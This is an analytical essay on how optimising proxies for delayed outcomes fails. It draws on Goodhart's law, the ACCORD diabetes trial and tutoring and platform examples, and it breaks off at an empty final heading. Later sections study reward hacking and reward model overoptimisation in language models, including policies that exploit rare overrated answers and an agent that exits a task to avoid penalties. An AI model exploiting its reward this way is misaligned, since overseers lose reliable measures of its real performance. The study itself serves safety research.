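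In Kawato's simulations, adapting to the surrogate index reduced the variance by 13.1%, while adapting to immediate purchases increased it by 9.8%. The index also let the experiment stop after an average of 1,846 participants instead of 2,062. Kawato chose the simulated customers so that the two approaches would have opposite effects, so these figures show that the choice of proxy can matter but don't show how much it usually matters. Using data from an anti-poverty programme in Pakistan, he estimated that adapting to household assets, the most useful of 20 traits, would have reduced the experiment's contribution to the variance by about 8%.

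Checking results after every participant and stopping at the first clear effect normally produces too many false alarms. Kawato's method avoids this with wider confidence intervals, which also allow for errors in estimating the index from a limited number of records. The intervals don't allow for a failure of surrogacy or comparability, and if either fails, the shop may reach the wrong conclusion after fewer customers.

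## Four ways optimisation breaks a proxy

A platform that recommends podcasts based on early listening relies on the relation between S and Y staying the same while it acts on that relation. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart warned that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." This is Goodhart's law, which people often quote in a shorter version: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Suppose a central bank notices that prices rise faster whenever a certain kind of bank deposit grows, and restricts those deposits to hold prices down. Savers can switch to other kinds of deposit, and the amount held in the restricted kind is then of little use for predicting prices.

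*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that produce Goodhart effects: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. It builds on an earlier essay by Garrabrant. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that these categories don't match what Goodhart originally discussed. Their model has no delay, and each mechanism works a little differently when the goal is an outcome that appears years later.

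### Selecting for luck

Regressional Goodhart occurs because a proxy score reflects partly the goal and partly other things, so selecting the highest scores selects for both. In the simplest model, the proxy score S is the goal Y plus noise. A state with a very high S probably has both a high Y and a lot of noise in its favour, so Y will be lower than S suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental of the four effects because no inexact measure can avoid it.

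Suppose tutoring programmes raise scores by 5 points on average. A very large trial of programme P finds a gain of 8 points, and a small trial of programme Q finds a gain of 10. If luck accounts for three quarters of the variation between trials as small as Q's, the best estimate for Q is 5 + ¼ × 5 = 6.25 points, and P is probably the better programme. If both trials had been equally noisy, Q would still have been the right choice, but a forecast of 10 points would have been too high.

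A school can detect luck of this kind without waiting for earnings data, by giving programme Q to another group of pupils and checking their scores the next summer. But chance in the trial doesn't explain all of the gap between S and Y. Q may teach a skill that raises test scores but that employers don't value. Every new trial will then confirm the gain in scores, and the school won't learn that the gain was worthless until the pupils are adults.

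Chance variation in the trial can mislead a school even when surrogacy and comparability both hold. This happens when the school uses the highest estimate without correcting it for chance, as Q-learning does.

### States outside the records

Extremal Goodhart occurs when strong selection on a proxy leads to states unlike those in which people observed its relation to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. One is that the analyst has fitted too simple a curve. Suppose h hours of homework a week add 10h − h² marks to a pupil's final grade, and the pupils in the records do one, two or three hours. Homework then adds 9, 16 or 21 marks, and a straight line fits all three figures to within a mark. Extended to eight hours, the line predicts a gain of 51 marks, but the real gain is 16.

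The other cause is that the relation itself changes beyond some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Its readings may predict storm damage reliably up to that speed and badly above it, even if someone has studied the milder days carefully.

In both cases, the overlap condition between the trial and the records fails. A school can check for overlap immediately, because the check needs only S and X. But if some pupils fall outside the records, the school can't tell whether that matters until their outcomes arrive.

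### Stricter blood-sugar targets

Doctors monitor type 2 diabetes with HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin that has sugar attached to it. It reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. Landman, van Hateren and colleagues (2010) cite an estimate that every one-point fall in HbA1c went with a 14% fall in deaths. A normal level is below 6%, so aiming for that seemed reasonable.

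The ACCORD trial, reported in *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008), tested this idea on 10,251 people. Their average age was 62, their median HbA1c was 8.1%, and all had cardiovascular disease or additional risk factors for it. The investigators randomly assigned them to intensive treatment, with an HbA1c target below 6.0%, or standard treatment, with a target of 7.0–7.9%. Within a year, the median had fallen to 6.4% in the intensive group and 7.5% in the standard group.

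If the earlier estimate had held, this gap of 1.1 points would have reduced deaths by about 15%. Instead, 257 patients died in the intensive group and 203 in the standard group, a 22% higher death rate (95% confidence interval 1% to 46%). The investigators stopped intensive treatment after an average of 3.5 years, by which time it had caused roughly one extra death for every 95 patients. The trial's main outcome, which combined heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, was slightly less common in the intensive group (352 patients against 371), but chance could explain that difference.

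Riddle, Ambrosius and colleagues (2010), in *Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality*, found evidence against the extremal explanation that HbA1c had fallen too low for these patients. Within the intensive group, the risk of death rose by 66% for each extra point of average HbA1c. Intensive treatment appeared more dangerous than standard treatment only among patients whose average stayed above 7%. Patients whose HbA1c fell substantially in the first year had about the same risk as those on standard treatment, while those whose HbA1c hardly moved had the highest risk, so a rapid fall doesn't seem to have been the problem either.

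A weakness of this analysis is that patients at the same level in the two groups may differ in how ill they are or in whether they take their medicines, just as tutored and untutored pupils with the same score may differ in motivation. Aggressive treatment had failed for a patient at 8% in the intensive group, whereas doctors treating the standard group were content with a level just below that. Riddle and colleagues also chose the analysis after the trial had begun, and they urge caution.

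Many doctors have blamed the extra deaths on hypoglycaemia, a dangerous fall in blood sugar that treatment can cause, but the evidence is mixed. *Cardiovascular disease and glycemic control in type 2 diabetes* reports that 10.5% of the intensive group had an episode that required medical help, compared with 3.5% of the standard group. *A Patient- and Function-Centric Model/Approach for Hypoglycemia Management in Older Adults* still gives hypoglycaemia as the likely cause. But according to NEJM Journal Watch, doctors could attribute few of the deaths to it. *Different levels of hypoglycemia in patients with type 2 diabetes* reports that, among patients who had severe episodes, annual mortality was higher in the standard group. Severe episodes may kill patients, or they may mostly happen to patients who are already frail.

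The drugs themselves are another possible explanation. *Revisiting clinical trials on glycemic control and cardiovascular risk* points out that the intensive group used several kinds of glucose-lowering drug much more. These patients also more often gained over 10 kilograms. A drug or a large weight gain could harm the heart in a way that HbA1c doesn't reflect.

A second large trial, ADVANCE, found no excess deaths. The figures below come from Gerstein and colleagues, from *Intensive blood glucose control and vascular outcomes* by Patel, MacMahon and colleagues, and from a comparison in *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes*.

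| | ACCORD | ADVANCE |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,251 | 11,140 |
| Median HbA1c at entry | 8.1% | 7.2% |
| Target with intensive treatment | Below 6.0% | 6.5% or less |
| Median HbA1c reached (intensive, standard) | 6.4%, 7.5% | 6.4%, 7.0% |
| Severe hypoglycaemia (intensive, standard) | 16.2%, 5.1% | 2.7%, 1.5% |
| Change in death rate with intensive treatment | +22% (+1% to +46%) | −7% (−17% to +6%) |

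If intensive treatment had the same true effect on deaths in both trials, chance would produce a gap this wide less than 2% of the time. The intensive groups reached the same HbA1c, so the level alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But doctors in ACCORD lowered HbA1c by about 1.7 points to reach that level, while doctors in ADVANCE lowered it by only 0.8.

ACCORD was therefore probably more extreme in how intensively doctors treated patients than in the blood-sugar level they reached. Many people with an HbA1c of 6.4% in older records would have had mild diabetes, and few would have had advanced diabetes controlled with several drugs. They had the same S as the trial patients but had reached it in a different way.

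HbA1c may also have become less useful over time. *Is HbA1c a valid surrogate for mortality in type 2 diabetes?*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, concludes that it is not. It notes that better blood sugar control was associated with fewer cardiovascular events in some older trials, conducted when HbA1c was generally higher and fewer patients took heart-protecting drugs such as statins.

### Raising the score by another route

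Causal Goodhart occurs when an optimiser acts on the proxy, or on one of its causes, in a way that breaks the proxy's link to the goal. It requires intervention as well as selection. A school that admits pupils with high scores also gets the motivation that produced those scores, but teaching pupils test tricks raises their scores without making them more motivated. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest example is a teacher who alters the grades.

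An optimiser can cause this effect even with a perfect model of the original relation. Wind speed is a good guide to where a windmill will produce power, but enough windmills in one windy area will slow the wind.

Some of Manheim and Garrabrant's diagrams have an arrow from the goal to the metric, as when learning raises a test score. A delayed outcome Y can't cause an earlier state S, so that arrow must be removed here. S and Y can be related only because S affects Y or because something earlier affects both. An action breaks the relation if it produces S without whatever made S predict Y.

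Athey and colleagues illustrate this with two kinds of advertisement. An informative ad makes people interested in an item, and interest leads both to clicks and to purchases:

informative ad → interest → click, purchase

clickbait ad → click

Among people shown informative ads, those who click are more likely to buy, because they tend to be interested in the product. A clickbait ad produces clicks without that interest, so its clicks don't predict purchases in the same way. Surrogacy fails because, among people who have clicked, knowing which ad they saw still helps to predict whether they will buy.

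Suppose half the people who click on informative ads leave the website at once, and a fifth of those who stay buy the item, so 10% of clicks lead to a purchase. If a clickbait ad brings 200 extra clicks but no extra purchases, an index based on clicks alone will wrongly predict 20. Athey and colleagues suggest adding the time people spend on the website as a second surrogate. If 20 of the 200 people stay for a while out of curiosity, the new index predicts 4 extra purchases, which is much closer to the true figure of zero. A designer who then fills the website with distractions to keep people there will make the second measure misleading too.

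The weekly notification that Sigerson and colleagues describe works the same way. Suppose that in past experiments, each extra percentage point of users who came back on day 7 came with another half point on day 60. A notification every seven days raises the day-7 figure by 4 points, so the team expects a gain of 2 points on day 60. But the reminders arrive on days 56 and 63, so they don't raise the day-60 figure. If some users have turned off notifications in annoyance by then, the figure may fall.

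The team could have noticed the problem in the first fortnight by checking return visits on days 6 and 8, which would also have risen if users had come to like the service more. Moving the long-term measurement to day 63 would make the notification look like a success, but only because the team would be counting visits prompted by its own reminders a second time.

Participants in the platform workshop disagreed about how far a proxy learned from one kind of experiment applies to another. Sigerson and colleagues suggest reconciling their views by comparing a new change only with past experiments that worked through the same mechanism. Under this rule, the notification could not validly be compared with changes that made the service more enjoyable.

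### Other people who know the score

In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own aims learns what the optimiser is scoring. Manheim and Garrabrant link one version to Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". In other cases, the optimiser creates the agent's motive by rewarding the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding the snakes.

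An agent can exploit a proxy just by choosing what to offer. Suppose a tutoring company has hundreds of programmes and wants the school to buy the profitable ones. The score is S = Y + X, where X here is anything that raises scores without raising earnings. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the agent favours options where the product of its own goal and X is high. If profit and X are each measured from their average, these are the programmes in which both are high or both are low. When the school picks the highest scores from the company's catalogue, it tends to pick programmes with a high X, which are now the profitable ones. The school's selection therefore connects profit with scores, even if the two were unconnected across all the company's programmes.

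People who publish clickbait or run ad farms earn money from visits, so they have good reason to produce whatever a ranking system rewards, and this can harm a delayed outcome. In a long experiment on the ranking of posts, Facebook switched off some of its quality measures against them for a random group of users. Activity rose at first but fell within two years.

The experiment measured the harm to users, not the publishers' motives, and Sigerson and colleagues present it as a case about content quality. The experiment probably also understates what would happen if Facebook removed the measures for everyone, because publishers would have much more reason to change their output for the whole platform than for a small group of users.

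Comparability fails in these cases and can keep failing. An index learned from last year's publishers may describe behaviour they have abandoned by the time the platform uses it. Delay also helps the agent, because the agent's own reward usually depends on S. A tutoring company sees new test results every summer and can adjust its programmes twenty times before the school sees the first pupils' earnings. In Esposito and colleagues' work on delayed feedback, early states similarly didn't help a learner whose opponent controlled the relation from state to loss.

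### What delay adds

When any of these mechanisms breaks a proxy, S may keep improving and the early data may look normal. In ACCORD, blood sugar fell within months. Riddle and colleagues report that the two groups had the same death rate for two years, but that in the third year the intensive group's rate was twice as high. Investigators who stopped after two years would have reported much better blood sugar and no extra deaths.

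The result changed again with longer follow-up. According to Diabetes on the Net's *ACCORD study design*, after nine years the earlier intensive treatment had no overall effect on mortality, although cardiovascular deaths were still more common. AAFP puts that excess at 20%. The sign of an effect on a delayed outcome can therefore depend on when it is measured.

Decisions accumulate during the delay. Suppose a platform launches one change a week based on S, and any harm takes two years to appear, as it did at Facebook. By then the platform will have launched 104 changes. If activity starts to fall, its engineers must work out which change caused it, and they may not be able to undo that change without disturbing later ones built on it.

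A long series of small changes can also take a platform far beyond its records without anyone noticing. If each change raises S by 1%, then after 104 changes S is 2.8 times as high as it was when the analyst learned its relation to Y. A check that compares each version only with the previous one will never detect this, because no single change looks unusual.

### Disputes over the taxonomy

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to Garrabrant's original essay, argues that regressional Goodhart isn't really Goodhart's law. Height is an imperfect guide to skill at basketball, so the tallest person is unlikely to be the best player. But if people of seven feet are still better on average than people of six feet three, a coach who selects on height hasn't made it a worse measure. The response suggests reserving "Goodhart's law" for failures that go beyond the error any imperfect measure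 brings.

This objection seems right about the word "collapse". Selecting only very tall players weakens the correlation between height and skill, because their heights vary less, but the average skill at each height stays the same. The category is still useful for judging how much disappointment to expect when nothing else has gone wrong. In the earlier example, programme Q had a measured gain of 10 points and a best estimate of 6.25. If later classes gain about 6 points, the school needs no further explanation, but if they gain 1 point, it should look for one of the other mechanisms.

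The essay also describes the adversarial category as too broad and suggests dividing it by how the incentives go wrong. A reward may be highest for the wrong behaviour, or it may favour the right behaviour in the end but punish the steps towards it. In one example, a learning agent was supposed to cross a room, but it was repeatedly penalised on the way and rarely reached the reward, so it learned to leave the room immediately, which ended the task without a penalty. An agent may also corrupt the information the optimiser relies on, as when executives at Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, inflated the earnings that determined their bonuses.

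Manheim replied in the comments that he and Garrabrant had already called this category less clear than the others and in need of more work. In a later paper on cases with several agents, he argued that conflicting goals or poor coordination bring about these failures, but that a single agent could also produce every one of them. For instance, a company that sells a school a programme of test tricks is carrying out causal Goodhart on the school's behalf.

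If that is correct, the adversarial category adds no new way for a proxy to break. It does call for a different remedy. A platform that discovers its mistake with weekly notifications can solve the problem by switching to a better measure, but if it switches measures to deal with clickbait, publishers will study the new one.

The categories also overlap, as Manheim and Garrabrant accept. Regressional and extremal Goodhart are defined by statistics, while adversarial Goodhart is defined by the presence of another agent, so it is hard to show that the four categories are separate or that they cover every case. The essay also raises this problem but concludes that a mixed list may be the best anyone can do.

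ACCORD could be an extremal failure, because doctors pushed HbA1c unusually hard, or a causal one, because the drugs may have harmed patients by a route that doesn't involve HbA1c. The distinction affects treatment. If low blood sugar itself was dangerous, doctors should set a higher target for all such patients. If the danger came from adding more drugs when the existing ones weren't working, they could keep the low target for patients who reach it easily and stop intensifying treatment for those who don't. Riddle and colleagues' results fit the second explanation better, but they come from comparing patients who responded well with patients who responded badly, and those groups weren't randomly assigned.

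## How far a proxy can be optimised before the outcome suffers

If a school searches a longer list of tutoring programmes for the one with the highest test scores (S), pupils' later earnings (Y) may rise, stay the same or fall. In the simplest case, they rise on average. Suppose each programme's S is its Y plus an independent error, and Y and the error are both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A programme's Y is then, on average, half its S.

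| Programmes searched | Average S of the winner | Average Y of the winner | Average Y if the school could select on Y itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

A school that took the winning score at face value would get only half of what it expected. But its pupils would still get 71% of the gain that perfect knowledge of Y would have brought. Searching more programmes always helps in this case, though each extra one adds less.

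*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the correlation between S and Y among the options with the highest scores. If Y and the error are both normal, the correlation falls towards zero as this top group shrinks, but extremely slowly. S therefore becomes less useful for ranking options within the group, even as the group as a whole keeps getting better. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this the benign form of the law.

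### Errors with heavy tails

Normally distributed errors are almost never enormous. Other errors occasionally are, and a wide search will find them. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows:

e^(tx) × P(error > x) → ∞ for every t > 0.

If two independent normal quantities with the same variance add up to 10, each is most likely about 5. If both are heavy-tailed, one is probably close to 10 and the other has a typical value.

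Suppose the proxy score S equals the outcome Y exactly, except that one tutoring company in a thousand has seen the test questions in advance. Seeing the questions adds a huge amount to a company's score, and the amount varies so much that it alone determines which of these companies scores highest. Leaks are equally common among good and bad companies.

| Programmes searched | Chance that at least one is leaked | Average Y of the winner | Average Y if there were no leaks |
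|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 0 | 3.9 |

The school that searches 10,000 programmes does no better than one that picks a programme at random. Most of the scores are exactly right, but the search selects one of the few programmes whose scores are wrong.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out several cases in which the error is independent of Y. A power-law error is heavy-tailed because the chance of exceeding x falls by a fixed factor each time x doubles. An exponential error is on the borderline of being heavy-tailed.

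| Y | Error | Average Y of the selected options as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Between fixed limits | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Between fixed limits | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average of all options |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | Keeps rising |
| Power law | Power law with a much heavier tail | Rises, then falls |

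The result therefore depends on how heavy the tail of the error is relative to the tail of Y. If some programmes are far better than the rest and measurement errors are modest, the highest score probably belongs to one of those programmes.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a rough limit on selection when errors follow a power law. If S and Y have a correlation of ρ across all the options, selecting a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about the top half, and with 0.99 it is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The formula is only a rough warning and can be far too strict. In one of their own examples, where Y also followed a power law, it gave a limit of about 1 in 256, but the harm began only at about 1 in 4 million.

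### Errors that depend on the outcome

If the error in S is independent of Y, selecting on S can't make the average outcome worse than choosing at random. A higher Y makes an option more likely to reach any given score, so the options that reach it are at least as good on average as the rest.

Without independence, this protection disappears. If the companies that obtain the test questions are mostly those that teach badly, with an average Y of −2, the school that searches 10,000 programmes will end up with a programme whose Y is about −2. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the average Y of the selected options can fall without limit, even when the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of Y. It's enough that the error has the heaviest tails for the worst options.

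Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which Y can't be negative and large errors occur mainly where Y is small. As selection gets stricter, the average Y falls towards zero, and it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. So when the error depends on Y, the weight of its tail isn't enough to predict how much strict selection will reduce Y.

They also show that dependence does much less damage when Y and the error are jointly normal. If Y varies more than the error, selecting on S keeps raising Y, whatever the correlation between Y and the error. But light tails don't guarantee this for other distributions. Suppose Y is normal with a variance of 1, and only mediocre options, those with Y between −1 and 1, have any error. If that error is normal with a variance of 4, the highest scores all come from mediocre options, so Y never rises above 1 however strict the selection. Kwa, Thomas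 and Garriga-Alonso (2024) give this example in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They put the limit at 0, but it should be 1, because selecting on S still favours a higher Y within the mediocre group.

When the proxy's error is independent of Y, the tail of the error determines whether gains in Y continue or disappear. Selection can do harm only when the error and Y are dependent. Independence is hard to believe for a delayed outcome, because the same action often produces both the early gain and the later loss. For example, test drills that replace reading for pleasure raise the score and lower Y.

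Feedback between an optimiser and the people it affects can also create such errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system whose users come to want more of whatever they have been shown. The designers' measure underestimated how far tastes would drift, but it had a correlation of 0.8 with users' real satisfaction across 100,000 versions of the system. The version that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, had a real value of only 986, while the best version had a real value of 56,539.

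### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

Developers who train language models on people's ratings usually limit how far the model can move. They first train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. They then train the language model to get higher predicted ratings, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which here is the model as it was before this training. The penalty is β times the KL divergence between the new behaviour P and the old behaviour Q:

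KL = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x)).

Kwa and colleagues prove that the KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. For any average reward, some policy reaches it with arbitrarily small KL divergence and no gain in real value. The policy does this by very rarely giving answers that the reward model vastly overrates.

Suppose the chance that the reference policy gets a reward above x is 1/x³. A new policy that gets more than 1,000 on 1% of its answers has an average reward of at least 10 and a KL divergence from the reference policy of 0.15. If it instead gets more than 1,000,000 on one answer in 100,000, the average is still at least 10, but the divergence falls to 0.0003. If the reference policy's rewards were instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the first new policy would have a divergence of about 5,000, and raising the average by 10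 would require a divergence of at least 50.

These policies exist in theory, but training may never find them. Developers can also rule them out by capping the reward, though a cap may be a mistake if real value is heavy-tailed. Capped rewards, for instance, would penalise a trading program no more for a ruinous loss than for a bad one.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written texts with two open reward models. The rewards for model-written text looked roughly normally distributed, while one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 points of reward, with a KL divergence of 13.35. The search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, but it found no sign of the enormous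 rewards at low KL divergence that the theorem requires.

### Overoptimisation curves

Light-tailed errors make an earlier finding harder to explain. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a "gold standard" reward in place of the true objective, trained reward models to imitate it, and then optimised language models against the imitations. As the KL divergence grew, the gold-standard reward first rose and then fell. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports that the effect was weaker when the reward model was larger or had more training data.

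If the errors had been light-tailed and independent of real value, the gold-standard reward should not have fallen. Kwa and colleagues think that the errors were probably not independent, and that answers which exploit a reward model tend to have features people dislike. They acknowledge that the reward models in the 2022 experiments may instead have had heavier tails than the open models they tested.

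Later experiments in other settings have produced similar failures, though not always. Karwowski and colleagues generated 30,400 combinations of small simulated environments and proxy rewards. In 19.3% of them, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation pressure increased. Each proxy was a blend of the true reward and a random one, so we can infer little from this figure about how often a carefully designed proxy would fail.

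*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) examines four more realistic tasks: controlling traffic, managing a pandemic, regulating blood glucose and training a language model on ratings. In each, the proxy was correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but unrestricted optimisation left the true reward lower than that policy had achieved. The process reward models that Tiwari and colleagues tested in 2026 failed even more abruptly, with accuracy near zero while the reward climbed. A decline in the true outcome is common enough to plan for, but we can't tell from these results where it generally begins.

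### Features that the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also omit part of the outcome, even if it is perfectly accurate about what it measures. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a content platform whose true value is the sum of four quantities: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The platform's proxy is the sum of the first two, which are easier to measure.

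If revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, optimisation could go like this:

| | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the platform gives up a little diversity and well-being for a lot of revenue and engagement, which is a good trade. But the proxy keeps rising even after the losses outweigh the gains, and the platform ends up worse off than when it started.

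Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles down, it drives the omitted features to their lowest possible level. Every fixed proxy that omits a feature eventually leaves people worse off than they were at the start if four further conditions hold. The features must compete for limited resources. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, as it is when each feature brings diminishing returns. At least one omitted feature must be able to fall low enough to outweigh the gains, and the optimiser must keep going. In the example above, the damage is limited because no feature can fall below zero.

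When an outcome is delayed, the features a proxy omits are often the ones that take longest to appear. In a school with a fixed number of timetable hours, test practice affects scores the next summer, while the benefits of friendship, health or a reading habit may take a decade to appear. Optimising the timetable only for summer scores will keep moving hours from these activities to test practice, and the data will appear to show progress every year.

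One remedy is to hold the omitted features constant. A school could reserve five hours a week for reading and let the optimiser rearrange only the rest. The school doesn't have to measure the late benefits to do this, but it does have to know which activities produce them.

People can also revise the proxy regularly, so that it always covers the features that matter most at the time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this guarantees improvement if the optimiser wastes nothing and doesn't change the world too quickly for people to react. Between revisions, the optimiser has to stay within the region where the current proxy is reliable. If people learn about an omitted feature after a year instead of a week, the optimiser has to move about fifty times more slowly to stay within that region.

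### Proxies that nobody can game

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) show why it is nearly impossible to find a proxy that is safe under any amount of optimisation. They call a proxy hackable if some policy earns more proxy reward than another but less true reward.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone gets more reward than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable as long as the robot either always or never cleans each room.

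However, the proxy becomes hackable again if the robot can clean a room on only some days. Cleaning only the attic, on 60% of days, earns an average proxy reward of 0.6 and is worth 0.6 to the owner. Cleaning the attic on half the days and the kitchen every day earns a lower proxy reward, 0.5, but is worth 1.5 to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that when the optimiser can choose any policy, including ones that act at random, only two kinds of proxy are unhackable: those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, as potential-based reward shaping ensures, and those that give every policy the same score and so are useless. But for any finite list of policies that differ in what they do, some useful but imperfect proxy is unhackable. A school that chooses among five fixed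 programmes might therefore have a safe proxy that would become unsafe if the school could adjust every lesson.

Skalse and colleagues accept that the definition is very strict, since it counts a proxy as hackable even if no realistic optimiser would find the two policies that expose it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that any misspecification, however small, allows some catastrophic proxy. But the proxy in the proof is artificial, and the researchers expect most natural proxies to be well aligned if they meet a strong enough condition. These theorems rule out a general guarantee that proxies are safe to optimise, but they don't show that a particular proxy will fail.

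### When to stop

Karwowski and colleagues use geometry to explain why the true reward rises and then falls. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then form a region with flat sides, and each reward has one direction in which it increases fastest. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction is less than 90°, the first steps increase both rewards. When the optimiser reaches a side of the region, it has to continue along that side, and this new direction may lower the true reward.

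Suppose a school has four spare hours a week. Each hour of test practice adds 1 to the proxy S and 1 to the outcome Y, while each hour of reading adds 2 to Y and nothing to S. The directions in which S and Y rise fastest are 63° apart. Maximising S alone fills the four hours with practice, which raises both S and Y by 4. The timetable is then full, so each further hour of practice has to replace an hour of reading, which raises S by 1 and lowers Y by 1.

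Their early-stopping rule uses only the proxy and an upper limit on θ. The optimiser stops as soon as the gain in S per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the steepest possible gain. While the school has spare hours, each hour of practice moves it a distance of 1 and raises S by 1. Once the timetable is full, each swap changes two activities by an hour, which is a distance of √2, so S rises by only 0.71 per unit. This is below the threshold of sin 63°, or 0.89, so the school correctly stops when the timetable is full.

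The limit on θ has to be correct. A school that believed the angle was at most 30° would use a threshold of 0.5 and keep cutting reading. But a school whose limit is too cautious can miss gains. If an hour of reading were really worth only 0.5, each swap would raise Y by 0.5, and a school that stopped at the full timetable would lose that increase.

In the 30,400 simulated cases, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. With a delayed outcome, evidence about θ has to come from finished experiments or expert judgement, because the current experiment reveals only S.

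### Staying where the proxy was learned

Laidlaw and colleagues require only that a proxy be positively correlated with the true reward over the states and actions that occur under the reference policy. In human traffic, for example, higher average speeds usually go with shorter journey times. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting less true reward than the reference policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and notes that it is less strict than Skalse's.

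They prove that maximising the proxy minus a suitable penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward, and that a stronger correlation permits a smaller penalty. A short calculation shows why. Measure S and Y in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, and let r be their correlation. Then Y = rS + e, where e has a variance of 1 − r² and is uncorrelated with S. Let g be the new policy's average gain in S, and let D measure how far it has moved:

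D² = average of (new frequency / old frequency − 1)² under the reference policy.

This is the χ² divergence. Some of the movement goes into raising S, and the rest can change e by at most √(1 − r²) × √(D² − g²). Therefore

gain in Y ≥ rg − √(1 − r²) × √(D² − g²).

With a correlation of 0.8, a policy that raises S by 1 while moving a distance of 1.2 must raise Y by at least 0.40. If it moves a distance of 2 for the same gain in S, the lower limit is −0.24, so Y may have fallen. There is no lower limit if the new policy does something that never happened under the reference policy, because D is then infinite. This applies to the test-tricks programme, because nobody in the old records had learned the tricks.

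Laidlaw and colleagues recommend comparing how often the optimised policy and the reference policy reach each state and take each action there. The usual KL penalty compares only the actions chosen in each state, and a small change in those actions can lead to very different states later. In their experiments, penalties based on the states reached gave higher true reward in every environment than penalties based on actions alone. The action-based penalties were hard to tune in some environments, either failing to prevent reward hacking or leaving little room for improvement.

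### When news of the peak comes late

All these methods are meant to stop an optimiser before the true reward falls. Delay makes it unreliable to watch the outcome instead and stop when it starts to get worse. The invented figures below illustrate the problem.

Let d be the optimisation pressure, and let the true value be d(2 − 0.5d). The value peaks at 2 when d = 2 and falls to zero at d = 4. An optimiser increases d by 0.5 a month, and outcomes arrive four months late.

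| Month | d | True value now | Latest value to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 (from d = 0) |
| 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 (from d = 1) |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 2 (from d = 2) |
| 9 | 4.5 | −1.1 | 1.9 (from d = 2.5) |

The result from the peak arrives in month 8, when the value has already fallen to zero. Nobody can tell yet that it was the peak, because it is only the best result so far. The first lower result arrives in month 9, when the value is negative.

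The overshoot equals the speed of change multiplied by the delay, here 0.5 × 4 = 2. With this curve, the resulting loss is half the square of the overshoot, so halving either the speed or the delay cuts the loss by three quarters. Partial outcomes that arrive earlier, such as Spotify's daily listening figures, can shorten the delay.

An optimiser can go more slowly without sacrificing much value. If it raises d by only 0.25 a month, the total value over the first eight months is the same as before, about 10.7. The fast optimiser makes its gains early and then loses them, while the slow one reaches the peak only in month 8. News of the peak reaches the slow optimiser in month 12, when d is 3 and the value is still 1.5.

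### What the limits cost

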